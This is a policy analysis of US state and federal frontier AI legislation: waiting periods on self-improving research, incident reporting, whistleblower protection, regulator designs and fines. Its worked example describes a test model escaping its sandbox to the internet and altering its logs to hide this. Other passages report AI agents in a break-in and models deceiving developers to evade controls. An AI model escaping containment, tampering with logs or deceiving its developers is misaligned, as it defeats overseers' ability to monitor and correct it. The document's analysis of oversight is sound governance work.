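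A waiting period limits how many times a year a lab can use one model to build the next. The table is based on the assumptions that each round makes research 20% faster and that training takes no time.

| Wait | Most rounds in a year | Research speed after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 114 times as fast |
| 60 days | 6 | 3 times as fast |
| 90 days | 4 | 2.1 times as fast |
| 9 months | 1 | 1.2 times as fast |

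These figures are upper limits, because they leave out the long time it takes to train a frontier model and because each round may bring a smaller gain than the last. A 14-day wait therefore changes little today. It would start to matter if rounds shrank to a few weeks, but even then it would allow an enormous acceleration. Anthropic chose a shorter wait than its chief executive recommends for the law, as one would expect from a lab that has to compete with others that do not wait.

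It would be more sensible to require human approval for a short list of decisions, such as starting a large training run or giving agents new permissions, than to require a person to read every line of code. If a colleague's daily code took an hour to review, it would take eight hours once the colleague produced eight times as much. A rule requiring line-by-line review would therefore stop most AI research or, more likely, lead people to approve code without reading it. To test whether staff are paying attention to the proposals they approve, an evaluator could plant harmless errors in them and count how many the staff catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays.

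Lifland and colleagues would ultimately prefer to limit the risk itself, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. That adds up to about 11% over a year, which is a very high risk to permit by law. Assessors have no reliable way to tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026 State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would cap the share of computing power used for frontier research and impose a waiting period. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), both rules would start on 1 April 2027, but the bill does not yet give the percentage or the length of the wait. It would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. From July 2027 a state agency could impose other limits on the rate of progress.

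The group's criticisms deserve particular attention because it supports the bill and advised one of its sponsors. The waiting period applies only to models above 10^25 operations, and a new model just below that size could probably do better research than an older, larger one that had completed the wait. Each developer could choose how to measure its computing power. Independent checks of the figures would not begin until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap, and the regulator could not audit the figures before then. A start-up could also do research with a large lab's newest model and sell the results back to the lab.

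*RTFB: California Bills AB 1 and SB 27* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that a companion bill, AB 1, would strengthen SB 53 by putting outside evaluators inside the labs and treating recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz supports both bills, but writes that a year ago he would not have endorsed one like SB 27, for fear that officials would carry it out badly or too aggressively.

### Objections to controlling research

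All these duties give outsiders a view of a lab's most valuable secrets. To check a waiting period, an evaluator has to know which models exist and what the researchers are doing with them, which would be valuable information to a competitor. Bank examiners have similar access to confidential records, and federal law makes it a crime for them to disclose what they learn. Amodei uses bank supervision as his model for embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has already let some in. A similar law for evaluators would be a good safeguard against leaks to competitors, but a weaker one against foreign spies, who would have more people to target.

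A second objection is that nobody can define what the law would limit. Khan's point that there is no agreed measure of self-improvement applies here too, and a single index can miss a model that is mediocre overall but exceptional at biology. Regulators could limit inputs instead, as SB 27 does, but inputs are an imperfect guide to capabilities, and an OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz cites worries about caps on shares of computing power. A waiting period depends least on measurement because it needs only a date and a definition of which models count.

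Slower research might also leave defenders with weaker tools. Parekh notes that Anthropic's models did much of the work of finding those 18,000 security issues, and hospitals and power companies need similar help before criminals get equally capable models. Anthropic's exemption for security work addresses most of this concern, though a lab could label ordinary research as security work. The publication rule does not help much here, since nobody should publish a list of unfixed flaws.

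The hardest objection is that developers outside the rules could catch up. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He puts the American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. If the lead is nine months and a law halves the American pace for a year while China's pace stays the same, the lead shrinks to three months. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and less to steal. If they slowed by a quarter, the lead would shrink only to six months.

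Nobody knows how much Chinese progress depends on American models, so either figure could be wrong. The reply also works only if American labs keep their weights and methods secure. Security rules are usually the cheaper ones to adopt first, but under the SAFE draft they might have to wait as long as rules on pace, since most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Only the Commerce Secretary's power to order an emergency halt would begin almost immediately.

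## Disclosure, incident reports, whistleblowers and board duties

Even an emergency halt depends on the Commerce Secretary learning of the danger, and the lab will usually know first. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that companies will sometimes disclose what they know even when no law requires it. If every seller can prove how good its product is, the seller with the best product will do so. Buyers then assume the silent sellers are worse, which gives the next best a reason to disclose too, and this repeats until only the worst stays silent.

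This theory fits AI labs badly because a lab cannot prove that its model is safe, and outsiders cannot tell whether a silent lab found a danger or never looked for one. The state laws therefore require labs to disclose certain information and forbid them from misleading people about catastrophic risk.

### What labs publish and what they may withhold

Under SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one. The report must give the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It can include all this in the "system card" that labs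 already publish with new models. Developers can publish the report at the same time as the model, which leaves outsiders no time to object before release.

A lab does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it keeps for its own use. Instead, large developers send summaries of their internal risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services in confidence. Both these summaries and incident reports are exempt from the public records law. There is good reason for this secrecy, since an account of how a model evaded its monitoring could help someone do the same, and labs would be less candid if competitors could read what they submit. But as a result, the public cannot tell whether the office acts on what it receives.

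A lab may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 gives no state office an express right to read the unredacted text, though the attorney general could demand it in an investigation. The yearly auditor in Illinois will see the unredacted documents, but the Illinois act entitles state officials only to a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

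### What counts as an incident

The laws differ most on whether somebody has to be hurt before a lab must report.

| Law or bill | What counts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Loss of control, or theft of or tampering with weights, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
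| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours from concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| SB 315 (Illinois, from January 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours from having good reason to believe it | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the Code | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
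| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | Any loss of control; any unauthorised access to weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception, as in California | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

The sponsors' June draft of the FRONTIER Act, like the July bill, did not require actual harm, but it left out deception and allowed 15 days to report, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The July bill added deception, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong commentary, reports that it cut the deadline to 72 hours. In Europe, the deadline depends on severity, as CSIS notes. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

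All three states also require a lab to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Suppose Alder, the largest of the invented labs, is testing a model's hacking skills on Monday 1 March 2027. At 9 a.m. the model finds a flaw in its test environment and reaches the internet. Staff notice at once and cut the connection at 9:50. The model has hurt nobody and damaged nothing. At 4 p.m. on Wednesday, engineers discover that the model also altered its own logs to hide what it was doing.

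| Law or bill | If the model only got out | If it also altered its logs |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No report | Probably a report, by 18 March |
| RAISE Act | No report | Probably a report, by 4 p.m. on 6 March |
| SB 315 | No report | Probably a report, by 4 p.m. on 6 March |
| EU rules | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| FRONTIER Act, if enacted as written in July | Report, by about 9 a.m. on 4 March | The same report, with the new facts added |

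The state entries are marked "probably" because Alder could argue that the deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk, and Alder would make the initial judgment. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception might also apply, though this test was of hacking. In Europe the answer would change if the model had broken into another company's computers or copied its own weights, because either could count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. The July FRONTIER bill clearly covers escapes without injuries, but it does not define "loss of control", so Alder might say that a model it stopped within fifty minutes was never out of its control.

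The same gap affects real incidents. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so SB 53 seems to have required a report only if the agents' behaviour met the test for deception. If one escape in a hundred injures someone, a rule that requires reports only after an injury will miss the other 99, which offer lessons without anyone being hurt. Aviation law avoids this by requiring American airlines to notify federal accident investigators immediately of certain dangerous events, such as a flight control failure, even if everyone lands safely. Pilots can also report their own mistakes to a confidential NASA programme, and the aviation regulator generally does not punish unintentional violations that they report promptly.

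A broad definition could also lead the office to overlook a serious report among many trivial ones, because test agents may stray in small ways every day. A sensible rule might require labs to report within 72 hours whenever a model reaches a computer outside the lab without permission, and to submit a monthly list of lesser escapes.

Officials would also have to interpret the reported totals carefully. A lab that has 10 escapes and detects 90% of them reports nine, while a lab that has 30 and detects 20% reports six. The second lab is more dangerous but looks safer because it monitors its models badly. Penalizing labs for incidents, rather than for hiding them, would make the totals more misleading.

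Labs may not have to prepare a separate report on the same event for each state, because all three states have a procedure for accepting compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of their own. New York would still require a copy of the report, and Illinois would accept the federal rule only if it also required independent audits.

### SB 53's first year

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, gave SB 53 its guiding idea, "trust but verify". Companies would design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and government would check their claims. After nearly a year, government checking is much less developed than company disclosure.

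The big developers have published frameworks, most of which existed before the law. How specific a framework must be is still unsettled. In November 2026, Ziosi and co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment listed the necessary level of detail and how to sort incident reports by urgency among the design choices California faces in carrying out the law. The statute gives little guidance on detail. It requires a lab to describe how it "approaches" each of ten subjects, whereas the New York State Senate's text will require a description "in detail" of how the lab "handles" them.

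An early dispute shows why the wording matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had rated as high risk for hacking. The group said that this rating triggered extra safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work by themselves for long periods. It did not believe this model could. To enforce the law, the attorney general would first have had to decide what OpenAI's sentence meant and how to measure long-term autonomy. Still, without a published framework, the Midas Project would have had no standard to check OpenAI's conduct against.

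Much less is public about incidents. The Office of Emergency Services' first annual summary, which will be anonymous and aggregated, is not due until January 2027, and neither is the attorney general's first report on employees' warnings. Ziosi and co-authors consider the law a critical first step, but say that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen its system for evaluating models. One member of the group now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.

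California's handling of the Hugging Face break-in also suggests that SB 53 has limited reach. The attorney general sued under older, more general laws, though he may have preferred them simply because they allow court orders as well as fines. OpenAI allegedly disclosed more than 80 losses of control to his investigators, but SB 53 would have required it to report only those that involved injury or serious deception. The state evidently learned a lot by asking for information that SB 53 does not require companies to report.

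The state can easily check whether a lab published its documents on time and covered every required subject, but it cannot easily judge whether a risk assessment is any good. An incident report has to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. Members of the public can also file reports, which might help when the victim is another company, but the office does not have to review them.

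### Employees who see a danger

Employees can tell a regulator what a company's disclosures leave out. In May 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI had used exit agreements to threaten departing staff with losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the threat. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

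SB 53 partly closes this gap. A "covered employee" may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The report can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate it. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue and recover legal fees. An employee who was dismissed, for example, has to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

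The limits lie in the definition. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are covered.

| Employee | What she reports | To whom | Protected in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tester | A catastrophic but legal danger | Attorney general | Yes, under SB 53 |
| Sales engineer | The same danger | Attorney general | Probably not |
| Sales engineer | A breach of the company's own framework | Attorney general | Yes, under general whistleblower law |
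| Safety tester | The same danger | A newspaper | Not under SB 53 |

The sales engineer can report the breach because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own framework. A precise framework therefore protects more employees than a vague one, since it makes more dangerous conduct illegal. The last case resembles that of the Anthropic and OpenAI staff who spoke to Axios in November. A tester who expects an escaped agent to do $20 million of damage to one company would also struggle to qualify for protection, because the law's threshold for a catastrophe is $1 billion.

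Illinois copied most of these rules and added its emergency agency to the list of recipients. It also amended its general whistleblower law to cover reports of violations of the new act, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). New York's legislators took whistleblower protection out of the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's general labour law already protects employees, former employees and many contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not it is illegal, so the removal matters less than it seems. In this respect the labour law is broader than SB 53.

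Federal law would be the natural place for a uniform whistleblower rule. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan protected employees who reported violations of federal AI laws, but would not have covered reports of dangers that were legal. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill lists no whistleblower provision. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would also cover reports of a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Its wording would be a good starting point, particularly because it protects independent contractors as well as employees, and labs often hire outsiders to attack their models.

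### When a lab weakens its own rules

Mission drift often shows first in a lab's written commitments. All three state laws, and the July FRONTIER bill, require a large developer to follow its framework and to publish its reasons within 30 days of any material change. This prevents labs from making such changes without telling anyone, but the explanation can come too late to matter. Suppose a model fails one of Alder's tests on 8 March. Alder loosens the test on 9 March, releases the model on 10 March and explains the change on 8 April. If Alder described the assessment truthfully at release, it has probably complied with SB 53.

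A stronger rule would require notice before a change. A law could let a lab tighten its framework immediately but require 60 days' notice before loosening it, and keep the old version in force for any model already in training. A lab stuck with a useless test, like the quick biology tests that Anthropic abandoned, could ask the regulator for a waiver. People would disagree about which changes count as loosening, since a revision can tighten one rule and relax another. The regulator could settle those disputes too, though this would add some delay.

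Under SB 53, a lab can keep its most ambitious promises outside the document it has a legal duty to follow. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* to meet the law and described its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The ban on misleading statements still applies to both, but a company that openly withdraws a voluntary promise has not misled anyone. Lawmakers could require labs to put every published commitment on catastrophic risk into the framework, though some labs would respond by promising less.

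**Named officers.** When a duty falls on a whole company, it may be that no individual takes responsibility for it. Since 2002 the chief executive and finance chief of every company listed in the United States have had to certify its accounts personally, and knowingly certifying false ones is a crime. No state AI law has an equivalent. New York asks for the names of three people who will answer the regulator's questions, but they need not have any power over safety. In Illinois the auditor must assess whether the company has named senior people to carry out its controls and given them enough authority. A rule modelled on the accounting one would require a named executive to certify, before each release, that the lab had followed its framework.

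**Board committees.** None of the three state laws requires an independent safety committee, although the companies in the White House accord have promised one. The closest duty in SB 53 requires large developers to share employees' anonymous warnings with directors every quarter, except with any director a warning accuses.

Corporate law may do more than the AI laws to make directors oversee safety. In 2015 listeria in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. Delaware's supreme court ruled in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) that shareholders could sue the directors, who had allegedly made no effort to set up a board-level system for monitoring food safety. OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Now that following a safety framework is a legal duty, directors who never asked whether their company was following it could face a similar claim. But such suits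 are hard to win, only shareholders can bring them, and they come after the damage is done.

Formal independence also doesn't guarantee effective oversight. A former dean of Stanford's business school, an accounting professor, chaired Enron's audit committee, which still missed the fraud. A safety committee would need to choose the auditor itself, hear from safety staff without executives in the room, and have the power to delay a release. Staff and investors could still defeat it by threatening to leave, as they did with OpenAI's board in 2023. The committee could resist that pressure more easily if the law required the delay, because an engineer who moved to a rival would find the same rule there.

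### Whether this is only paperwork

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions", whereas safety requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. This is a little harsh, since the law also requires large labs to carry out their stated intentions. But the paper is right about verification, and a lab could satisfy most of the law with well-written documents, without changing what its engineers do.

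Supporters of disclosure mostly defend it as preparation for future policy. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says it builds "the information infrastructure that future AI policy will need". Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues on libertarian grounds that disclosure lets lawmakers respond to demonstrated risks without writing fixed technical methods into law. Stanford Law School acknowledges that lawmakers also had little choice, because SB 1047, which contained stronger provisions, was vetoed.

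Evidence from disclosure rules in other industries is mixed. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows in 1998, and a study by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie linked the grades to a fall of about 20% in hospital admissions for food poisoning. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data and found no such effect. A salmonella outbreak before the grades were introduced had made the later years look better by comparison. Restaurant grades also had advantages that a lab's transparency report lacks, because an inspector awarded them and customers could read them at a glance and eat elsewhere. Few people can judge a lab's summary of its biology tests, and people endangered by a model they don't use can't protect themselves by choosing another lab.

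Disclosure is likely to help mainly through expert readers, such as prosecutors, auditors, journalists and rival labs. They need facts they can compare, as King and Lenox had for chemical plants. Illinois will require machine-readable summaries, which should make comparison easier, but each lab will still choose what to measure. A short list of facts, the same for every lab, would be more useful than another long document. It could include the date a lab first used each model internally, the hours outsiders spent attacking its safeguards, and the number of times a model reached a computer it had no permission to use.

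## Who enforces the rules and with what powers

Comparable facts about labs are useful only if somebody can act on them. In 2026, the chief executives of three leading labs each proposed an authority that could, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, described another. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, the three executives agree that outsiders should test frontier models before release but disagree on whether only the government should have the final say.

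| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who pays | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic): an agency like the FAA | Left open, within four named risks | Left open | The government, after an outside assessment |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind): a body like FINRA | The body, at first in consultation with the labs | Mostly the industry | Nobody at first; later the body, under federal oversight |
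| Sam Altman (OpenAI): an international forum, partly like the IAEA | The forum, made up of governments and experts | Left open | The forum could deny access to the technology |
| Gillian Hadfield: licensed private regulators | Government sets the outcomes; private regulators write the detail | The labs, through fees | The private regulator, or the government by suspending a licence |

The first three designs borrow from institutions with long records, so a legislator can check how those institutions have performed.

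### The aviation regulator

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argues that the risks are now clear enough to justify rules that go beyond disclosure. Under his proposal, outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a federal agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block or reverse a model's release.

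The FAA delegates much of its certification work to aircraft makers' own employees. At Boeing, about 1,500 people did this work under an FAA office of a few dozen. Boeing gave its 737 MAX software that could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made the software about four times as powerful, and some of the FAA officials who needed to know did not learn of the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered the software, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

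A House committee later found several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of safety concerns and did not pass them on. But FAA officials also made a bad decision with information they had. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it three days after the second crash, after China and the European Union had done so.

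Amodei's outside testers would be more independent than Boeing's employees were. The internal teams that labs promised in the White House accord are closer to Boeing's arrangement, except that they don't answer to a regulator. The MAX also shows the danger of changing a product after its assessment, which labs do constantly. In 2020 Congress stopped the FAA from delegating decisions on certain critical features until the agency had checked the assumptions about how pilots would react. An AI statute could similarly let private testers handle routine work while officials examined any new kind of ability themselves.

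The FAA still has a good overall safety record despite delegation. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airline killed more than one person. The agency's slowness is a bigger obstacle to copying it, because certifying a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years. Amodei complains in the same essay that drug regulators take seven or eight years and will not cope with the new medicines AI produces. An AI regulator that worked at either speed would still be testing models long after their makers had replaced them.

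### The stockbrokers' regulator

In July 2026, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. Labs would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, passing them could become a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States. The body would use benchmark scores, not training computation, to decide which models count as frontier, and would eventually write its own secret tests.

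Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports that within days the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. By December the administration had obtained a weaker commitment from the companies, which promised to hire their own auditors.

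FINRA has much more power than Hassabis's proposed body would have at the start. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) explains that FINRA can fine its members, suspend them or bar them for good, which ends their business because membership is compulsory. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve FINRA's major rules, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. This is much faster than legislation, and a body that had to replace outdated AI tests every few months would need a similar process.

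FINRA's record is mixed. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. Avoiding odd eighths kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police those dealers, but outsiders exposed the practice using a price database. The dealers paid about $1 billion to settle the resulting lawsuits, and the SEC made the self-regulator put more members of the public on its board.

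FINRA also failed to stop Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage it supervised while he ran the largest known Ponzi scheme. The SEC failed too, despite repeated and detailed warnings, so his case is poor evidence that a government agency would have done better. A study of the whole profession by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that 44% of those who lost their jobs after misconduct found another in the industry within a year. To its credit, FINRA publishes the register of advisers that made the study possible, but the results suggest that it often tolerates repeat offenders.

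The Nasdaq case is the most relevant to AI, because the body Hassabis proposes could coordinate a slowdown among the labs. Dealers who belonged to a self-regulator used a shared practice to protect their profits, and labs could do the same by calling a restriction on output a safety measure. The supervising agency would have to approve any slowdown and examine the evidence for it.

An AI body would also have far fewer members than FINRA, which has more than 3,000. Expelling an average member costs FINRA about 0.03% of its fees, while a body with five equal members would lose 20%. Thomas is probably right that a small membership is easier to watch, but it also makes each member harder to punish. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the remaining labs to make up any lost fees. Funding would otherwise be a minor problem. FINRA's whole budget of $1.3 billion, split among a dozen labs,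 would be about $108 million each, and Alder, the largest of the invented labs, spends about $10 billion a year on AI.

American constitutional law limits what a private regulator could do alone. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court found that a private organisation probably cannot exercise that power without prior government review. A private AI body might therefore need a government official's approval before blocking a model, which would leave the final decision to the official.

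### Private regulators that compete

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes several private regulators instead of one. The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to develop a biological weapon than existing tools already do. The regulators, which would be licensed companies, would work out the tests and precautions needed to achieve it, and each lab would have to hire one. A lab in good standing with its regulator would be in good standing with the government. Hadfield developed the idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

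Hadfield argues that private regulators competing for customers could raise money to invent better tests, while a government office has to wait for its budget. Labs might choose the most lenient regulator, as they might with private verifiers. Hadfield replies that a regulator that failed to deliver the outcomes the government requires would lose its licence and all its business.

The reply works only if the government can notice a failure. If the required outcome were a limit on self-driving car accidents, the government could count crashes, but catastrophes are too rare to count. If a lax regulator approved models that together had a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 90% chance that none had happened after ten years. Officials would have to judge the regulator's tests instead. Thomas points out that they would need to develop and run their own tests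 to do this, which duplicates the work they had delegated.

The threat to revoke a private regulator's licence is also weaker in a small market. Hadfield expects fewer private regulators than companies, so five frontier labs might have only two or three. If the government suspended one of two regulators, the other would have a monopoly, and some labs would have no regulator until they switched.

No government has tried a regulatory market for frontier AI. Credit rating agencies are a partial precedent, since bond issuers choose and pay them, and many rules rely on their ratings. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the older agencies' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well. Hadfield's companies would face stricter oversight than the rating agencies faced at the time. But the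 finding, like the Gujarat experiment, is a reason for the government to decide which company regulates each lab, at least until officials can tell good companies from bad ones, though this would remove some of the competition her case depends on.

### Licences and emergency orders

The current federal bills mostly put the final decision with the Commerce Department. They differ in what happens if nobody there does anything.

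Under the MONITOR Act, a lab could not release an advanced model without approval. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, outlined a similar rule in October. Federal experts would write the standards, and a covered model would have to pass an independent audit before release (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Under either proposal, an unclear test result would probably keep the model off the market.

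The July version of the FRONTIER Act had the opposite default. A lab could release its model unless the Secretary of Commerce ordered otherwise, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the procedure:

- A licensed private assessor that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.
- The Secretary could issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model, which would expire after 45 days. The lab would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent.
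- A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by making a fresh finding.
- The lab could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington.

Each order would have to include the reasons for it and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. Anthropic had none of these protections when the government used export controls against it in June 2026. The bill would also have made this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A president could still have tried to use export controls on another ground, such as access by foreigners.

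The bill defines "imminent" more loosely than the word suggests. An imminent catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is any foreseeable and material risk of a disaster above the bill's thresholds. A Secretary could argue that a model with a small but steady chance of helping a terrorist meets this definition every day it is on sale. A lab would answer that "imminent" must require something more, and a court would have to decide, possibly during an emergency.

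The SAFE AI Act draft would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The revised FRONTIER Act also keeps a blocking power, but it may have changed the July bill's time limits and burden of proof, which are worth keeping.

If the president signed the SAFE draft on 1 March 2027, its emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most other duties would not begin until September 2028. The July FRONTIER bill gave the new Under Secretary 180 days to write the main rules, which would have meant 28 August 2027 with the same signing date. During either gap, the Secretary could halt a model before there was any standard to judge it by. Officials need time to hire staff and consult the public, but Congress could make simple duties, such as registering models and reporting escapes, start within weeks.

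### Wrongful delay and wrongful release

A regulator can err by holding back a safe model or by allowing the release of a dangerous one. The cost of delay depends mainly on what people would use in the meantime. The popular assistant in the earlier example brings $20 billion in benefits a year. Assuming a disaster counts as a $130 billion loss, the table shows the minimum chance of preventing it that would justify an order's cost. The longer period covers a provisional order followed by one final order.

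| Model | Cost of 45 days | Break-even chance | Cost of 135 days | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use, with no substitute | $2.5 billion | 1.9% | $7.4 billion | 5.7% |
| Unreleased, and 10% better than the model it would replace | $250 million | 0.19% | $740 million | 0.57% |

Stopping a model before release therefore does much less harm than withdrawing it once customers depend on it. This is a strong argument for checking models before release, even if emergency orders remain available afterwards. The argument is weaker for a model that could do something new, such as finding flaws in hospital software before criminals do, because users would have no comparable model to use in the meantime. An order also prevents a disaster only if the lab can fix the danger while the order lasts.

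False alarms will be common if dangerous models are rare. Suppose 2 models in 100 are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. It will flag about 12 models, of which about 10 are safe. The test is still useful because it catches nearly all the dangerous models, but a lab whose model is flagged needs a quick second test and a way to appeal.

A licensing law also has to specify what happens when the regulator is late with its tests. OpenAI's blueprint would let the lab go ahead without them. If labs had to wait instead, an underfunded agency could hold up the whole industry.

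Drug regulation shows how hard it is to balance speed and safety. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines, and review times roughly halved within a decade. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the agency approved just before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. A sensible AI rule might let the regulator extend its deadline once, for a fixed period and with written reasons. After that it would have to approve the model or issue an order that the lab could challenge.

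### What fines can deter

The July FRONTIER bill set a maximum fine of $1 million a day for each violation of its ordinary duties, and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the ordinary rate, a lab with $20 billion in yearly revenue that committed one violation lasting 100 days would face a maximum fine of $100 million, or 0.5% of that revenue.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Share of yearly revenue |
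|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, counted as a single violation | $1 million | 0.005% |
| July FRONTIER bill, ordinary duty | $100 million | 0.5% |
| EU AI Act, 3% ceiling | $600 million | 3% |
| July FRONTIER bill, emergency order | $1 billion | 5% |

Whether a fine deters a lab depends on what the lab gains by breaking the rule. If a lab skips an audit that costs $5 million, a $100 million fine is more than enough, even with only a one-in-four chance of getting caught. But if releasing a model 100 days too early raises the lab's revenue by 10% over that time, the lab gains about $550 million before costs, and the same fine would be a modest business expense. The EU's maximum fine would exceed that gain, but it would deter the lab only if the lab was nearly certain to get caught and to pay in full.

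Even the emergency fine of $10 million a day might not deter a large lab. A lab with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so if nearly all of it came from the suspended model, the lab could pay the fine and keep selling. The bill made wilful violations a crime, which is probably a stronger deterrent for executives. Congress could also require a lab to give up whatever it earned from an illegal release, in addition to paying the fine.

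The largest financial threat in the bill was suspension. A 45-day halt would cost the same lab up to $2.5 billion in revenue, about 25 times the ordinary fine after 100 days. The Secretary could impose it on a preliminary determination, before any hearing. An official could therefore punish a company severely without proving a violation, by issuing an order and letting it expire. Amodei accepts a power to block models but wants safeguards against political favouritism, and a fast hearing is one of the most important.

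### States as a second line of enforcement

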